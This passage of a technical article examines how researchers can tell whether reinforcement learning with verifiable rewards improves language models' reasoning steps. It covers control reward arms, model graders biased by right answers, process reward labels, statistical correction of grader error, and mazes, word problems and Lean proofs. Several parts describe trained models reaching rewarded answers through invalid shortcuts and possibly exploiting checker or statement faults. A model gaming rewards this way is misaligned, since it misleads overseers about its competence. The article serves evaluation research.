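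The training also has to match, including the problems and number of steps. Researchers should choose the best prompt on a separate set of problems, since choosing it on the test problems would inflate the untrained model's score. Three seeds may be too few for the random arm, given how much its results varied for Mao and colleagues.

Wrong labels also need to be checked, because if some are actually right, the wrong-label arm gets part of the true reward and will look too good. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some right answers with the model's most common wrong ones. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels, but at 50%, Llama got worse, as did Qwen on graph problems. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models on labels that had been checked to be wrong,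 and they did clearly worse than models trained on clean data.

### Dividing a gain of 25 points

Suppose a paper reports that RLVR raised a model's score from 50% to 75%. Another group runs all five arms, using the best prompt in each, and gets these invented averages:

| Arm | Score | Points above the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, no training | 50% | – |
| Best prompt, no training | 61% | 11 |
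| Format reward | 64% | 3 |
| Random reward | 66% | 2 |
| Wrong-label reward | 67% | 1 |
| True reward | 75% | 8 |

Of the 25 points, 11 needed no training, 6 came from training with a reward that didn't depend on whether the answer was correct, and only 8 needed the true reward.

The split of the 6 points into 3, 2 and 1 is much less meaningful. The effects of the three control rewards can't simply be added together, because the same change, such as presenting answers more clearly, could account for most of the improvement in all three. If repeated runs of each arm typically differ by 2 points, the differences between these arms may also be noise, though the gap of 8 would be much harder to explain that way.

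The model may owe more than 8 points of its gain to being rewarded for right answers. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the true reward, it wrote more code at first, then less as its solutions in ordinary language improved. A model could likewise gain 6 points from a habit and then replace it with something better, and subtracting scores wouldn't reveal the replacement. The 8 points could also come from something other than better reasoning, since shortcuts can earn the true reward too.

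## Grading reasoning steps without being swayed by the answer

Even if a model scores 8 points higher when trained with the true reward than with any control reward, finding out whether its reasoning steps improved still requires reading the traces. Another language model usually does this because there are too many traces for people to read. Wen and colleagues needed more than 120,000 traces from two models to measure CoT-Pass@K on 60 AIME problems at K = 1,024.

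A grading model may solve the problem itself and approve any steps that end in the same answer. Its grade then depends on the final answer, just as the reward does.

### Planting flaws behind right answers

Sun and colleagues designed a dataset to expose this habit. They took problems with sound solutions, mainly from GSM8K and the harder MATH collection, and damaged either the solution or the problem while keeping the final answer. They checked all 1,001 resulting examples by hand. Maya's problem can illustrate the four kinds of damage.

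| Flaw | How the researchers made it | What it would look like in Maya's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | They removed a fact from the problem but kept the solution | The story no longer mentions giving pens away, but the solution still subtracts 5 |
| Shuffled steps | They put the steps in random order | "24 − 5 = 19, and 4 × 6 = 24" |
| Missing step | They deleted an essential step | "She buys 4 packs of 6 pens, so she has 19 left" |
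| Circular reasoning | Another model wrote an argument that assumes its conclusion | "It must be 19, since only 19 fits the story" |

There were also two control sets of 861 solutions each, one with sound steps and right answers and the other with bad steps and wrong answers. A grader that checked only the answer would score perfectly on both controls and miss every planted flaw.

Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3. Their instructions were to base the grade strictly on the validity of the reasoning, and the prompt included six examples, one of them a shuffled solution that deserved a 1. Any grade below 3 counted as noticing a flaw. Each model gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and marked down at least 97.4% of those with wrong answers. As noted earlier, they marked down fewer of the solutions with flawed steps but right answers, from 25.2% for o1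 to 83.4% for Claude Fable 5. GPT 5 marked down 51.6%.

Sun and colleagues considered whether the models had recognised the wrong-answer solutions by their style, since Gemini 3 Flash had written them all. They generated 240 more that imitated the style of the original solutions, and the five models they retested still caught between 88.75% and 99.58% of them.

Most models identified circular reasoning. Many had trouble with shuffled steps, and all did poorly on missing steps. In one problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The damaged solution subtracts 20 to get 40, then gives 25 miles as the distance between the stops. DeepSeek-R1 detected that the solution never used the 15 miles, but gave full marks on the assumption that the student must have done the subtraction "internally".

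Sun and colleagues call this *answer confirmation bias*: a right answer in the solution pushes the grader towards approving the steps.

### How people did on the same task

The researchers also recruited 195 American adults, who worked on 240 items based on GSM8K. They solved 80.8% of the problems and marked down 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers, a gap of 6.3 points. Every model solved at least 94.7% of the problems, so the same gap was at least 11 points for Claude Fable 5 and at least 43 for GPT 5.

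Some of the participants' success came from harsh marking, since they also marked down 16.9% of the flawless solutions. To correct for this, we can take the share of flawless solutions a grader approves and subtract the share of flawed ones it approves. People score about 58 points on this measure, which is better than GPT 5 (at most 48) but worse than the best model, Claude Fable 5 (at least 74). The comparison still favors people somewhat, because the models also had to grade the harder MATH problems.

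Two of the four flaws, missing steps and shuffled steps, are debatable. People were close to chance on missing steps, perhaps because they filled the gaps without noticing or thought them harmless. GPT-5.4 described the order of one shuffled solution as "not ideal" but reported no real logical flaw. Trace validity requires each step to follow from earlier ones, so a shuffled solution fails, but a teacher checking whether a student understood the problem might fairly pass it. The models had an example telling them to mark such solutions down, so some of their low scores reflect a failure to follow the marking scheme rather than to recognise bad reasoning.

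Sun and colleagues suspect that training on outcome rewards causes the bias, but they acknowledge that they didn't test this. Testing it would require comparing copies of a model that differ only in that training. They also note that some newer models do much better, which may mean their developers have already found ways to reduce the problem.

### Tracing the answer's influence inside a model

Sun and colleagues looked for the bias in the internal activations of four open-weight models. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations, to detect whether a solution was valid. They trained it on sound solutions that the model had approved and flawed ones that it had rejected. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe was about 89% accurate on new examples of these two kinds, but less than 50% accurate on flawed solutions that the model had approved.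 As the model wrote out its evaluation of these approved but flawed solutions, the probe's estimate that they were valid rose from about 0.5 to more than 0.8.

Sun and colleagues conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's representation of invalid reasoning. But the probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict instead of the solution's validity, because in the training examples a solution was valid exactly when the model approved it. Such a probe would necessarily fail on flawed solutions that the model approved.

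They also trained a probe on data that included those solutions. It correctly classified 84.0% of the shuffled solutions, whereas GPT-oss-20B rejected only 22.8%. For that flaw, at least, the model's activations contained useful information that its verdicts didn't reflect.

A second experiment tested cause and effect by *patching*, which means replacing some of a network's activations with activations from another input. The researchers took flawed solutions that a model had approved and added 1 to the answer, so 19 became 20. They recorded the activations at the wrong answer and inserted them while the model processed the original solution. They also tried changing the answer in the text. The table gives the share of approvals that turned into rejections.

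| Model | Wrong answer in the text | Patching every layer | Patching one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

The answer clearly has a large effect on the verdict. It is less certain that a right answer had been hiding the flaw, because a model that missed the flaw for some other reason would also reject the solution once its answer became wrong. In one example, GPT-oss-20B approved a circular derivation and then, after patching, rejected it because a coefficient in the answer was 22 instead of 21. It still did not object to the circular argument.

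### Step labels that come from final answers

Developers train a *process reward model* to score individual solution steps, so it seems like a better grader. How well it does this depends on where its training labels come from. Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2023) proposed an automatic method. Another model, the completer, continues the solution several times from a given step. The step's *soft label* is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and its *hard label* is 1 if any of them does.

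Suppose a solution to Maya's problem begins "4 × 6 = 25". The completer continues it eight times, and in six of those it corrects the error and ends at 19. The wrong step gets a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1. A good first step in an olympiad problem may get a soft label of only 0.125, because the completer solves the problem in one of eight attempts.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) attributes errors in these labels to both the completer's skill at correcting mistakes and its failures later in the solution. *SCAN* (2025) explains that the label estimates the completer's chance of reaching the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. A better completer will fail less often after good steps, but it may also correct more bad ones.

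Predicting eventual success is useful for other purposes, such as deciding which partial solution to continue. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers call models that make this prediction "process reward models." Anyone measuring trace validity therefore has to check whether a particular model's scores measure validity or predict success.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared labels from different sources by training 7-billion-parameter process reward models on them and testing the models in two ways. In the best-of-8 test, the model picks one of eight solutions, and the score is how often the chosen solution has the right answer. The other test, *ProcessBench* (2024), uses solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if any. The model must find that step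 or conclude that there isn't one. Later steps don't count, because they may follow correctly from a wrong value. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracies on flawed and sound solutions.

| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | *ProcessBench* F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations, new data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
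| A model judging each step of the new data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The process reward model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, even though its dataset was the smallest, but it ranked behind two of the others on the best-of-8 test. That test counts only answers, so it can penalise a model that grades steps well. If the model gives a low score to a flawed solution with a right answer, it may end up choosing a solution with a wrong answer. The differences on this test are small, though, and none of the four models beat choosing the most common of the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time.

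Zhang and colleagues then looked at the 521 *ProcessBench* cases that have a right answer but a wrong step. Averaged over four problem sets, the model trained on *Math-Shepherd* data found the error in 3.8% of cases and the one trained on human labels in 38.2%. Several other public process reward models were partly checking the answer, since they gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

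To improve the labels, Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions for which the continuations and a model judge agreed on where the error was. In solutions that reached the right answer, the resulting 7-billion-parameter model located 53.9% of the errors and the 72-billion-parameter model located 58.1%.

Sun and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter version, which rejected 93.8% of solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of flawed solutions with right answers. They speculate that labels from continuations may be partly to blame, or that the model gives too little weight to whether earlier steps support the current one. For this grader, a model judge also had to agree with the labels, but the judge may have had the same bias.

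Human labels are still needed even when automatic ones are available. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low *ProcessBench* score for a model trained on pseudo-labels and concludes that process annotations remain particularly important for finding errors.

### Testing the grader before using it

Researchers can measure how much the answer influences a grader by combining the same steps with different answers.

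| Steps | Stated answer: 19 | Stated answer: 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 24, and 24 − 5 = 19 | The grader should approve the steps | The grader should approve the steps |
| 4 × 6 = 25, and 25 − 5 = 19 | The grader should reject the steps | The grader should reject the steps |

The instructions must specify that the stated answer isn't one of the steps, since an answer of 18 doesn't follow from a line ending in 19. Differences in approval rates within each row measure the effect of the answer, and differences within each column measure the effect of the steps.

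Sun and colleagues had no solutions with valid steps and wrong answers, and their two sets of flawed solutions contained different kinds of errors. GPT 5 caught at least 97.4% of the flaws when the answer was wrong and 51.6% when it was right, but this gap may partly be because the flaws behind the wrong answers were easier to find. Keeping the steps identical and changing only the final answer removes this problem.

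Another precaution is to hide the answer. Deleting the last line isn't enough in Maya's problem, because 19 also appears in the final calculation. Researchers can instead show the grader one step at a time, with only the problem and the steps before it. The grader can still work out that the answer is 19, but it judges "4 × 6 = 25" before seeing that the solution also reaches 19, so the match can't sway it. The bias can still affect how it grades the final step, because that step contains the answer.

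Asking the grader to locate the first error also helps, because a general complaint can be right by luck. Even a correct location doesn't prove that the grader understood the error. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that correctly identified the faulty step in a problem about handshakes, then "corrected" the answer to 22 when it should have been 12. The paper therefore also requires a working correction. This excludes some shallow criticism, but a grader could produce the correction by solving the problem from scratch, so on its own this requirement would bring back the original difficulty.

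People then need to check a random sample of the traces under study. Planted flaws can show whether a grader is biased, but its error rate on them may differ from its error rate on a model's natural mistakes. The sample has to include traces the grader approved, since reading only the rejected ones can't reveal how many bad traces it let through. The checkers should not know the grader's verdict or whether a trace comes from before or after training. Ideally, they shouldn't see the answer either, because people also judge flawed solutions less accurately when the answer is right.

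### Correcting for the grader's errors

The human-checked sample gives two rates. *True acceptance* is the share of valid traces that the grader approves, and *false acceptance* is the share of invalid traces that it approves. If a share *v* of all traces is valid, then

observed approval rate = v × true acceptance + (1 − v) × false acceptance

Solving for *v* gives

v = (observed rate − false acceptance) / (true acceptance − false acceptance)

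Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for studies that use a language model as the grader.

Suppose a grader approves 80% of a model's traces and its true acceptance is 90.5%, the lowest figure for any model in the study by Sun and colleagues. If its false acceptance is 48.4%, as GPT 5's was on the planted flaws, the corrected share of valid traces is

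(0.80 − 0.484) / (0.905 − 0.484) ≈ 75%

With Claude Fable 5's false acceptance of 16.6%, it is

(0.80 − 0.166) / (0.905 − 0.166) ≈ 86%

These examples combine rates from different models, so they don't describe any real grader, but they show that the same 80% can be too high or too low. In the second example, the grader wrongly rejects about 8% of all traces and wrongly accepts only about 2%, so the true share is higher than the observed share.

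The corrected figure is less precise than it looks, because the grader's two acceptance rates are also estimates. Suppose the grader reads 1,000 traces, and its error rates are measured on 100 traces that people labelled valid and 100 they labelled invalid. The variance formula from Lee and colleagues then gives a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way for the estimate of 75% and 8 points for the estimate of 86%. The margin is wider for the worse grader because the correction divides by the difference between its two acceptance rates, and a small difference magnifies every error. In both examples, labelling more valid traces would narrow the margin more than labelling more invalid ones.

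### How the grader can create an apparent gain

The correction still works if the share of valid traces changes, as long as the grader's true and false acceptance rates stay the same. Training could easily change those rates. If it makes traces tidier and more confident without making them more valid, the grader may accept flawed traces it would have rejected before.

Here is an invented example in which training has no effect on validity.

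| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Traces that are really valid | 50% | 50% |
| True acceptance | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| False acceptance | 16.6% | 48.4% |
| Traces that the grader approves | 54% | 69% |
| Corrected share, using the rates from before training | 50% | 72% |

The raw approval rate rises by about 16 points although nothing has improved. Correcting both figures with the old rates increases this false gain to about 22 points.

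*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) used language models to look for errors in reasoning traces on GSM8K. It found that RLVR made the traces more locally coherent, especially on problems where the answer went from wrong to right. The paper warns that a locally coherent trace isn't necessarily valid. A grader that favours right answers would also produce larger measured gains on those problems, so some of the improvement in coherence may not be real.

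Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case in which correcting two models' grades with the same error rates made a real comparison worse. The task was to grade answers to biology questions, not reasoning traces, but the arithmetic is the same. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the grader, Gemma was 12.7 points behind in the raw grades and 33.0 points behind after the correction (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3).

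The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. The gap between its true and false acceptance rates was 38 points for Qwen and only 9 for Gemma. Estimating the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ did better. It starts from the human labels for each model and adjusts them using the grader's verdicts, giving those verdicts less weight when the grader is poor. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval that still excluded the true difference.

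Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim when the rates are poor or differ a lot between models. In a study of training, people would therefore need to check separate samples from before and after training. Even this can't fully correct a comparison made with a bad grader.

### The judge used for CoT-Pass@K

The same concerns apply to DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues used as the judge for CoT-Pass@K, the measure that showed a lasting advantage for the trained model on AIME. They instructed the judge to strongly emphasize the reasoning process, listed kinds of error to look for and asked for a final yes or no. They gave it the whole solution, including the answer.

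CoT-Pass@K credits only traces with right answers, so a grader's verdicts can affect the result only on those traces. The graders in the study by Sun and colleagues did worst on them.

Wen and colleagues had the judge read each trace three times and reported results that required approval in one, two or all three readings. If the judge accepts 30% of flawed traces on each reading, and the readings are independent, it will accept only 0.3³, or 2.7%, on all three. But the readings come from the same model, which may repeat its mistakes. If it accepts the same 30% of flawed traces every time, three readings are no better than one. The judge did sometimes give different verdicts on the same trace, so repetition probably helped, though less than the calculation suggests.

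They also checked some verdicts by hand, concentrating on hard problems where the base model reached a right answer through flawed reasoning. In one, the base model had to find a distance inside a tetrahedron. It used a wrong volume formula, put wrong values into a determinant, and wrote "After calculating the values" without showing any calculation. Its answer, 104, was right, but the judge caught both the wrong formula and the wrong values. Such cases show that the judge can find flaws behind right answers, but not how often it accepts flawed traces from the trained model.

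The judge's mistakes could favour either model. The more flawed traces with right answers a model produces, the more likely the judge is to wrongly credit it with a valid solution. If a model writes 20 such traces for a problem, and the judge accepts 10% of traces like these, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. This helps whichever model produces more of them. If that is the base model, as Wen and colleagues believe, the trained model's real advantage is larger than it appears.

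On the other hand, the prompt lists missing steps as an error, so the judge may reject terse solutions that are mostly sound. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work showing that model graders can give longer text higher scores. If training made the traces longer, this bias would exaggerate the trained model's advantage. To find out which bias is larger, people would need to grade a random sample of traces with correct answers from both models, without knowing which model wrote them.

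## Using tasks where a program can check every step

On some tasks, the rules for each step are exact enough for an ordinary program to check the traces, so nobody has to grade them. The program checks the steps and the answer separately, so a right answer doesn't affect the check on the steps. But few tasks have rules this exact, and most of the models tested this way are small.

### A search that a program can replay

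In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find routes through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving a route, the models wrote out a search in the form that the search algorithm A* would produce. Kambhampati and colleagues base their view that such text needn't mean anything to a reader partly on this study.

A* keeps an open list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored. It gives each cell *n* a score:

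f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g is the number of steps from the start, and h is the distance to the goal ignoring walls. A cell 6 steps from the start and 4 columns and 3 rows from the goal scores 6 + 7 = 13. A* repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest score, moves it to a closed list, and adds its free neighbours to the open list. When it takes the goal, it traces the route back to the start.

The trace has an entry for each cell that the search opens or closes. The checker replays these entries while keeping its own lists of open and closed cells. It rejects the trace if an entry moves into a wall or closes a cell that was never opened, or if the search leads to a different route than the model gives. A separate check tests only whether the route uses legal moves and ends at the goal.

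Valmeekam and colleagues trained their models from random weights, without pretraining. They used the design of a small Qwen model with its vocabulary cut to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. They trained one model on 500,000 loop-free mazes and another on 500,000 grids with randomly placed walls. Each of the five test sets had 1,000 mazes from a different generator.

### How closely the route followed the search

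The model trained on loop-free mazes found a correct route in 79.9% of new mazes from the same generator, and 97.7% of those routes had a valid trace. The model trained on mazes with random walls found a correct route in 56.2% of new mazes of that kind, and 81.1% of those routes had a valid trace.

The paper describes this as a "pronounced lack of correlation" between right answers and valid traces, which overstates how weak the link is. In both models, a valid trace was a very good sign of a right answer. The paper's accuracy figures and count of trace errors imply that, for the loop-free model, about 98% of valid traces came with a right route, compared with about 3% of invalid ones. For the random-wall model, the figures were about 97% and 10%. Part of this link exists because the checker rejects a trace that doesn't match the route.

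The link between correct routes and valid traces weakened on longer searches. Another model was trained on 50,000 mazes whose traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of its correct routes had valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it found a correct route only 16.2% of the time, and 51.8% of those routes had valid traces.

### Traces from the wrong maze

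Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on swapped traces, pairing each maze and its correct route with a trace from a different maze. These models never wrote a valid trace. The table shows how often each model found a correct route.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | No traces | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | Loop-free, same generator | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
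| Loop-free | Loop-free, long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Loop-free | Caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Random walls | not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Caves | not reported | 62.1% | 95.4% |

A trace from the wrong maze raised accuracy from 10% to 83%, slightly more than a correct trace did. The models' gain from writing a trace therefore didn't come from following valid steps. Mixing correct and wrong-maze traces gave worse results than using mostly one kind, so Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the traces' consistency matters more than their meaning.

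The result looks different in a larger model, Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and ordinary pretraining. They fine-tuned it on 50,000 loop-free mazes with the traces written in English.

| Training data | Same generator | Long corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

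Valmeekam and colleagues consider this largely consistent with their main result, because the model trained on swapped traces did far better than the untrained model, which scored 1.3% on the first test. But the model trained on routes alone did even better, so the swapped traces added nothing on these tests. Correct traces added 21 points on mazes with long corridors, and every correct route there had a valid trace. As the paper notes, the model may have seen mazes in pretraining, in which case it only needed to learn the answer format.

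### What reinforcement learning did to the search

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the small models further with GRPO. The table gives each model's results before and after this training, on new mazes of the kind it had trained on. The last column is the product of the other two, which is the share of all mazes that the model solved with a valid trace.

| Model before GRPO | Right routes | Valid traces among right routes | Right route and valid trace |
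|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free, correct traces | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% | 78% → 88% |
| Loop-free, half swapped | 61.8% → 87.9% | 81.2% → 73.6% | 50% → 65% |
| Loop-free, three-quarters swapped | 60.0% → 91.2% | 30.3% → 13.2% | 18% → 12% |
| Loop-free, all swapped | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% | 46% → 39% |

Accuracy rose every time, but the validity of the traces rose in some cases and fell in others. The share of correct routes with valid traces fell in the half-swapped model only because it solved many more mazes. The random-wall model did get worse at searching, since it solved fewer mazes with a valid trace than before.

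That last result fits poorly with the theorem by Wen and colleagues, which predicts that valid traces will become more common if they succeed more often than invalid ones. In the random-wall model, valid traces succeeded about 97% of the time and invalid ones about 10%. Yet across the five test sets, valid traces fell from 39.7% of all attempts to 32.8%, after a small rise halfway through training. The theorem covers only the training problems, but valid traces also declined on new mazes of the same kind.

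Malformed traces became rarer, while traces whose first error was closing a cell that the search had never opened rose from 18.0% to 40.2% of attempts. One possible explanation is that many of these traces still led to right routes, so training rewarded them and made them more common, like the successful shortcut among the invalid traces in the earlier example. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report how often each kind of error came with a right route. It also reports only one GRPO run for each model.

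### Word problems with a known structure

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from partly the same group, tests how far the maze result extends to other tasks. It uses iGSM, a program that generates school-style word problems and records which quantities each one depends on. The checker requires every step to use exactly the right quantities and correct arithmetic, and the last step to give the quantity the question asks for. To keep numbers small, all arithmetic wraps around at 23, so 21 + 18 = 16.

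Researchers trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems needing up to 15 operations, then tested them on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty. A model trained only on valid traces answered 98.8% of the 15-operation problems correctly, and 0.5% of those correct answers had invalid traces. At 23 operations, it answered 58.0% correctly, and 31.6% of those correct answers had invalid traces.

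Many of these failures were less serious than they might seem from the figure. Of the 750 invalid traces with right answers at 23 operations, 352 didn't follow the required format well enough for the checker to read them. Another 234 contained a slip that happened to give the right value, such as using a different quantity of the same size. If Maya also owned 6 pencils, the model might multiply 4 packs by the number of pencils. In 119 more, the model later multiplied a wrong value by zero. The steps were still wrong, but such errors are more likely to give a right answer when there are only 23 possible values than in ordinary arithmetic.

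Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. In the shuffled versions, they scrambled the order of the tokens in the opening sentences and left the rest intact.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
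| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Always answering 0 would score about 15%, so the models with swapped traces or none had learned almost nothing useful for the hardest problems. Swapped traces were again no better than no trace. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar mazes had different layouts but the same grid size, while harder word problems need a longer chain of calculations, which the model has to write down.

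The lightly shuffled traces show how a trace can fail a strict checker and still be useful. None of them passed, yet the model did as well as the one with correct traces. The 2-point gap between them is too small to be meaningful, since two runs of the same recipe differed by 10 points at 23 operations. The jumbled opening still contained the names and values, and the later sentences were readable. A single pass-or-fail result for the whole trace hides this, so it helps to report the location and type of the first error.

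A checkable task also lets researchers test what people infer from a trace's style. In earlier work on iGSM, researchers took the models' habit of calculating only the necessary quantities as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues found that models trained on traces with unnecessary calculations also wrote unnecessary calculations. They then gave the original model familiar problems but asked for a different quantity. Among its correct answers at 20 operations, the share of traces with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, or from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more distracting facts. They conclude that the habit comes from how the questions are posed. That seems too strong because over 90% of the traces still had no unnecessary steps, though the extra steps mostly led towards the original question.

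### When the answer is itself an argument

In mazes and word problems, a model can reach the right answer through wrong steps. This can't happen with a formal proof, because the steps are the answer. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs, would reject a proof that 4 × 6 − 5 = 19 if one of the steps was "4 × 6 = 25", even though the conclusion is true.

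*Boule or Baguette?* (2026) retrained a model with 7 billion parameters to write proof steps in Lean and then label its attempt a success or a failure. On a sample of longer problems, the label was often right even though the steps didn't run correctly in Lean. All 52 complete proofs that Lean accepted had the right label, but this was guaranteed, since a valid proof means the statement is true.

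Because a program can check every step, proofs are unusually good evidence of reasoning even after training. If developers reward a model for proofs that the Lean proof checker accepts, the model will get better at producing them, but the proofs will still be valid reasoning. A shortcut would have to exploit a fault in the checker or in the statement being proved.

Faults in the statement are the more common danger. Lean can't check whether 4 × 6 − 5 is the right translation of Maya's story. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a plausible-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because it allows zeros. Nobody could prove that version, but if a mistake made a theorem too easy, Lean would accept a proof that didn't establish the intended result. Xena also looked at 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean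 code in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis establishes

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds:

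1. The statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where experts had already vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Using several checkers matters because Lean itself has had a bug that could have made it accept a false proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran separate checks on all 175,187 files. He found the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proofs don't depend on any other unproved assumption.

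Alpöge and Claude produced a valid argument for a major theorem, and its validity doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. The problem was open, so they couldn't have copied the proof. AI systems can therefore produce long, valid chains of reasoning.

Lean checked the proof but not the traces that led to it, so the certificate doesn't show that Claude's traces were valid or that they describe how it reached its ideas. It also doesn't show how much Alpöge and Claude each contributed. Alpöge steered the approach, and Claude did more of the work towards the end. Claude later put together a timeline of the discovery, but it is a reconstruction that a proof checker can't verify.

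The proof's length also shows that a valid argument can look very different from the thinking behind it. A version released five days later had about 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too. People are still working out how to explain the proof. The 22 November draft of Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of several AI models, was 265 pages long and still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove.

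### Proofs in ordinary language

Models write most proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check directly. A person or another model has to decide whether "it follows easily" hides a small step or a missing one. Answer confirmation bias takes a different form here because every attempt ends with the statement to be proved. The grader can't use that conclusion to tell good attempts from bad ones, and usually knows that it is true. Missing steps are then the main danger, and Sun and colleagues found that all their model graders were poor at noticing them.

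*QEDBENCH* (2026) compared model graders with human experts on university-level proofs. Two experts graded each proof where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The experts gave full credit for any sound method. The model graders gave inflated marks. Favouritism towards models from the same family explained little of this, adding at most about 0.03 to a score.

Paying for a stronger grader may not help much. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap open-weight models matched frontier models on pass/fail agreement, at 1% to 10% of the cost. Requiring a unanimous vote made accepted proofs more likely to be good, but it missed more good proofs than a majority vote did.

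In the earlier example, three independent readings each accept 30% of flawed proofs, so only about 3% of flawed proofs pass all three. But if each reading accepts 90% of good proofs, a unanimous vote accepts only 73% of them. A majority vote accepts 97% of good proofs, along with 22% of flawed ones.

Developers also use such graders to supply the reward. *QED-Nano* (2026) trained a small model to write proofs this way, after comparing candidate graders on two sets of solutions. People had graded the first set, which contained 438 solutions to 22 problems. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, had graded the second, which used 60 problems from the training data. The candidates differed very little on the second set, but that comparison measures agreement with Gemini. If Gemini misses a certain kind of gap, a grader that misses it too will look accurate, and the model in training will earn full marks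 for proofs that contain it.

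## Testing whether the written reasoning affects the answer

Checking every step of a trace with a program doesn't show whether the model used those steps to get its answer. Researchers test this by altering the trace and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Ways to interfere with a trace

| Test | Applied to Maya's problem | A result that suggests the trace matters |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the trace short | Stop after "4 × 6 = 24" and ask for the answer | The model becomes less likely to answer 19 |
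| Altering a step | Change 24 to 26 and let the model continue | It answers 21 |
| Replacing the trace with filler | Put a row of dots where the trace was | It stops getting 19 |

Researchers can also plant a hint in the problem, such as a wrong answer attributed to a professor, and check whether the trace mentions it. This tests whether the trace reveals what influenced the answer, but not whether the trace itself affected the answer.

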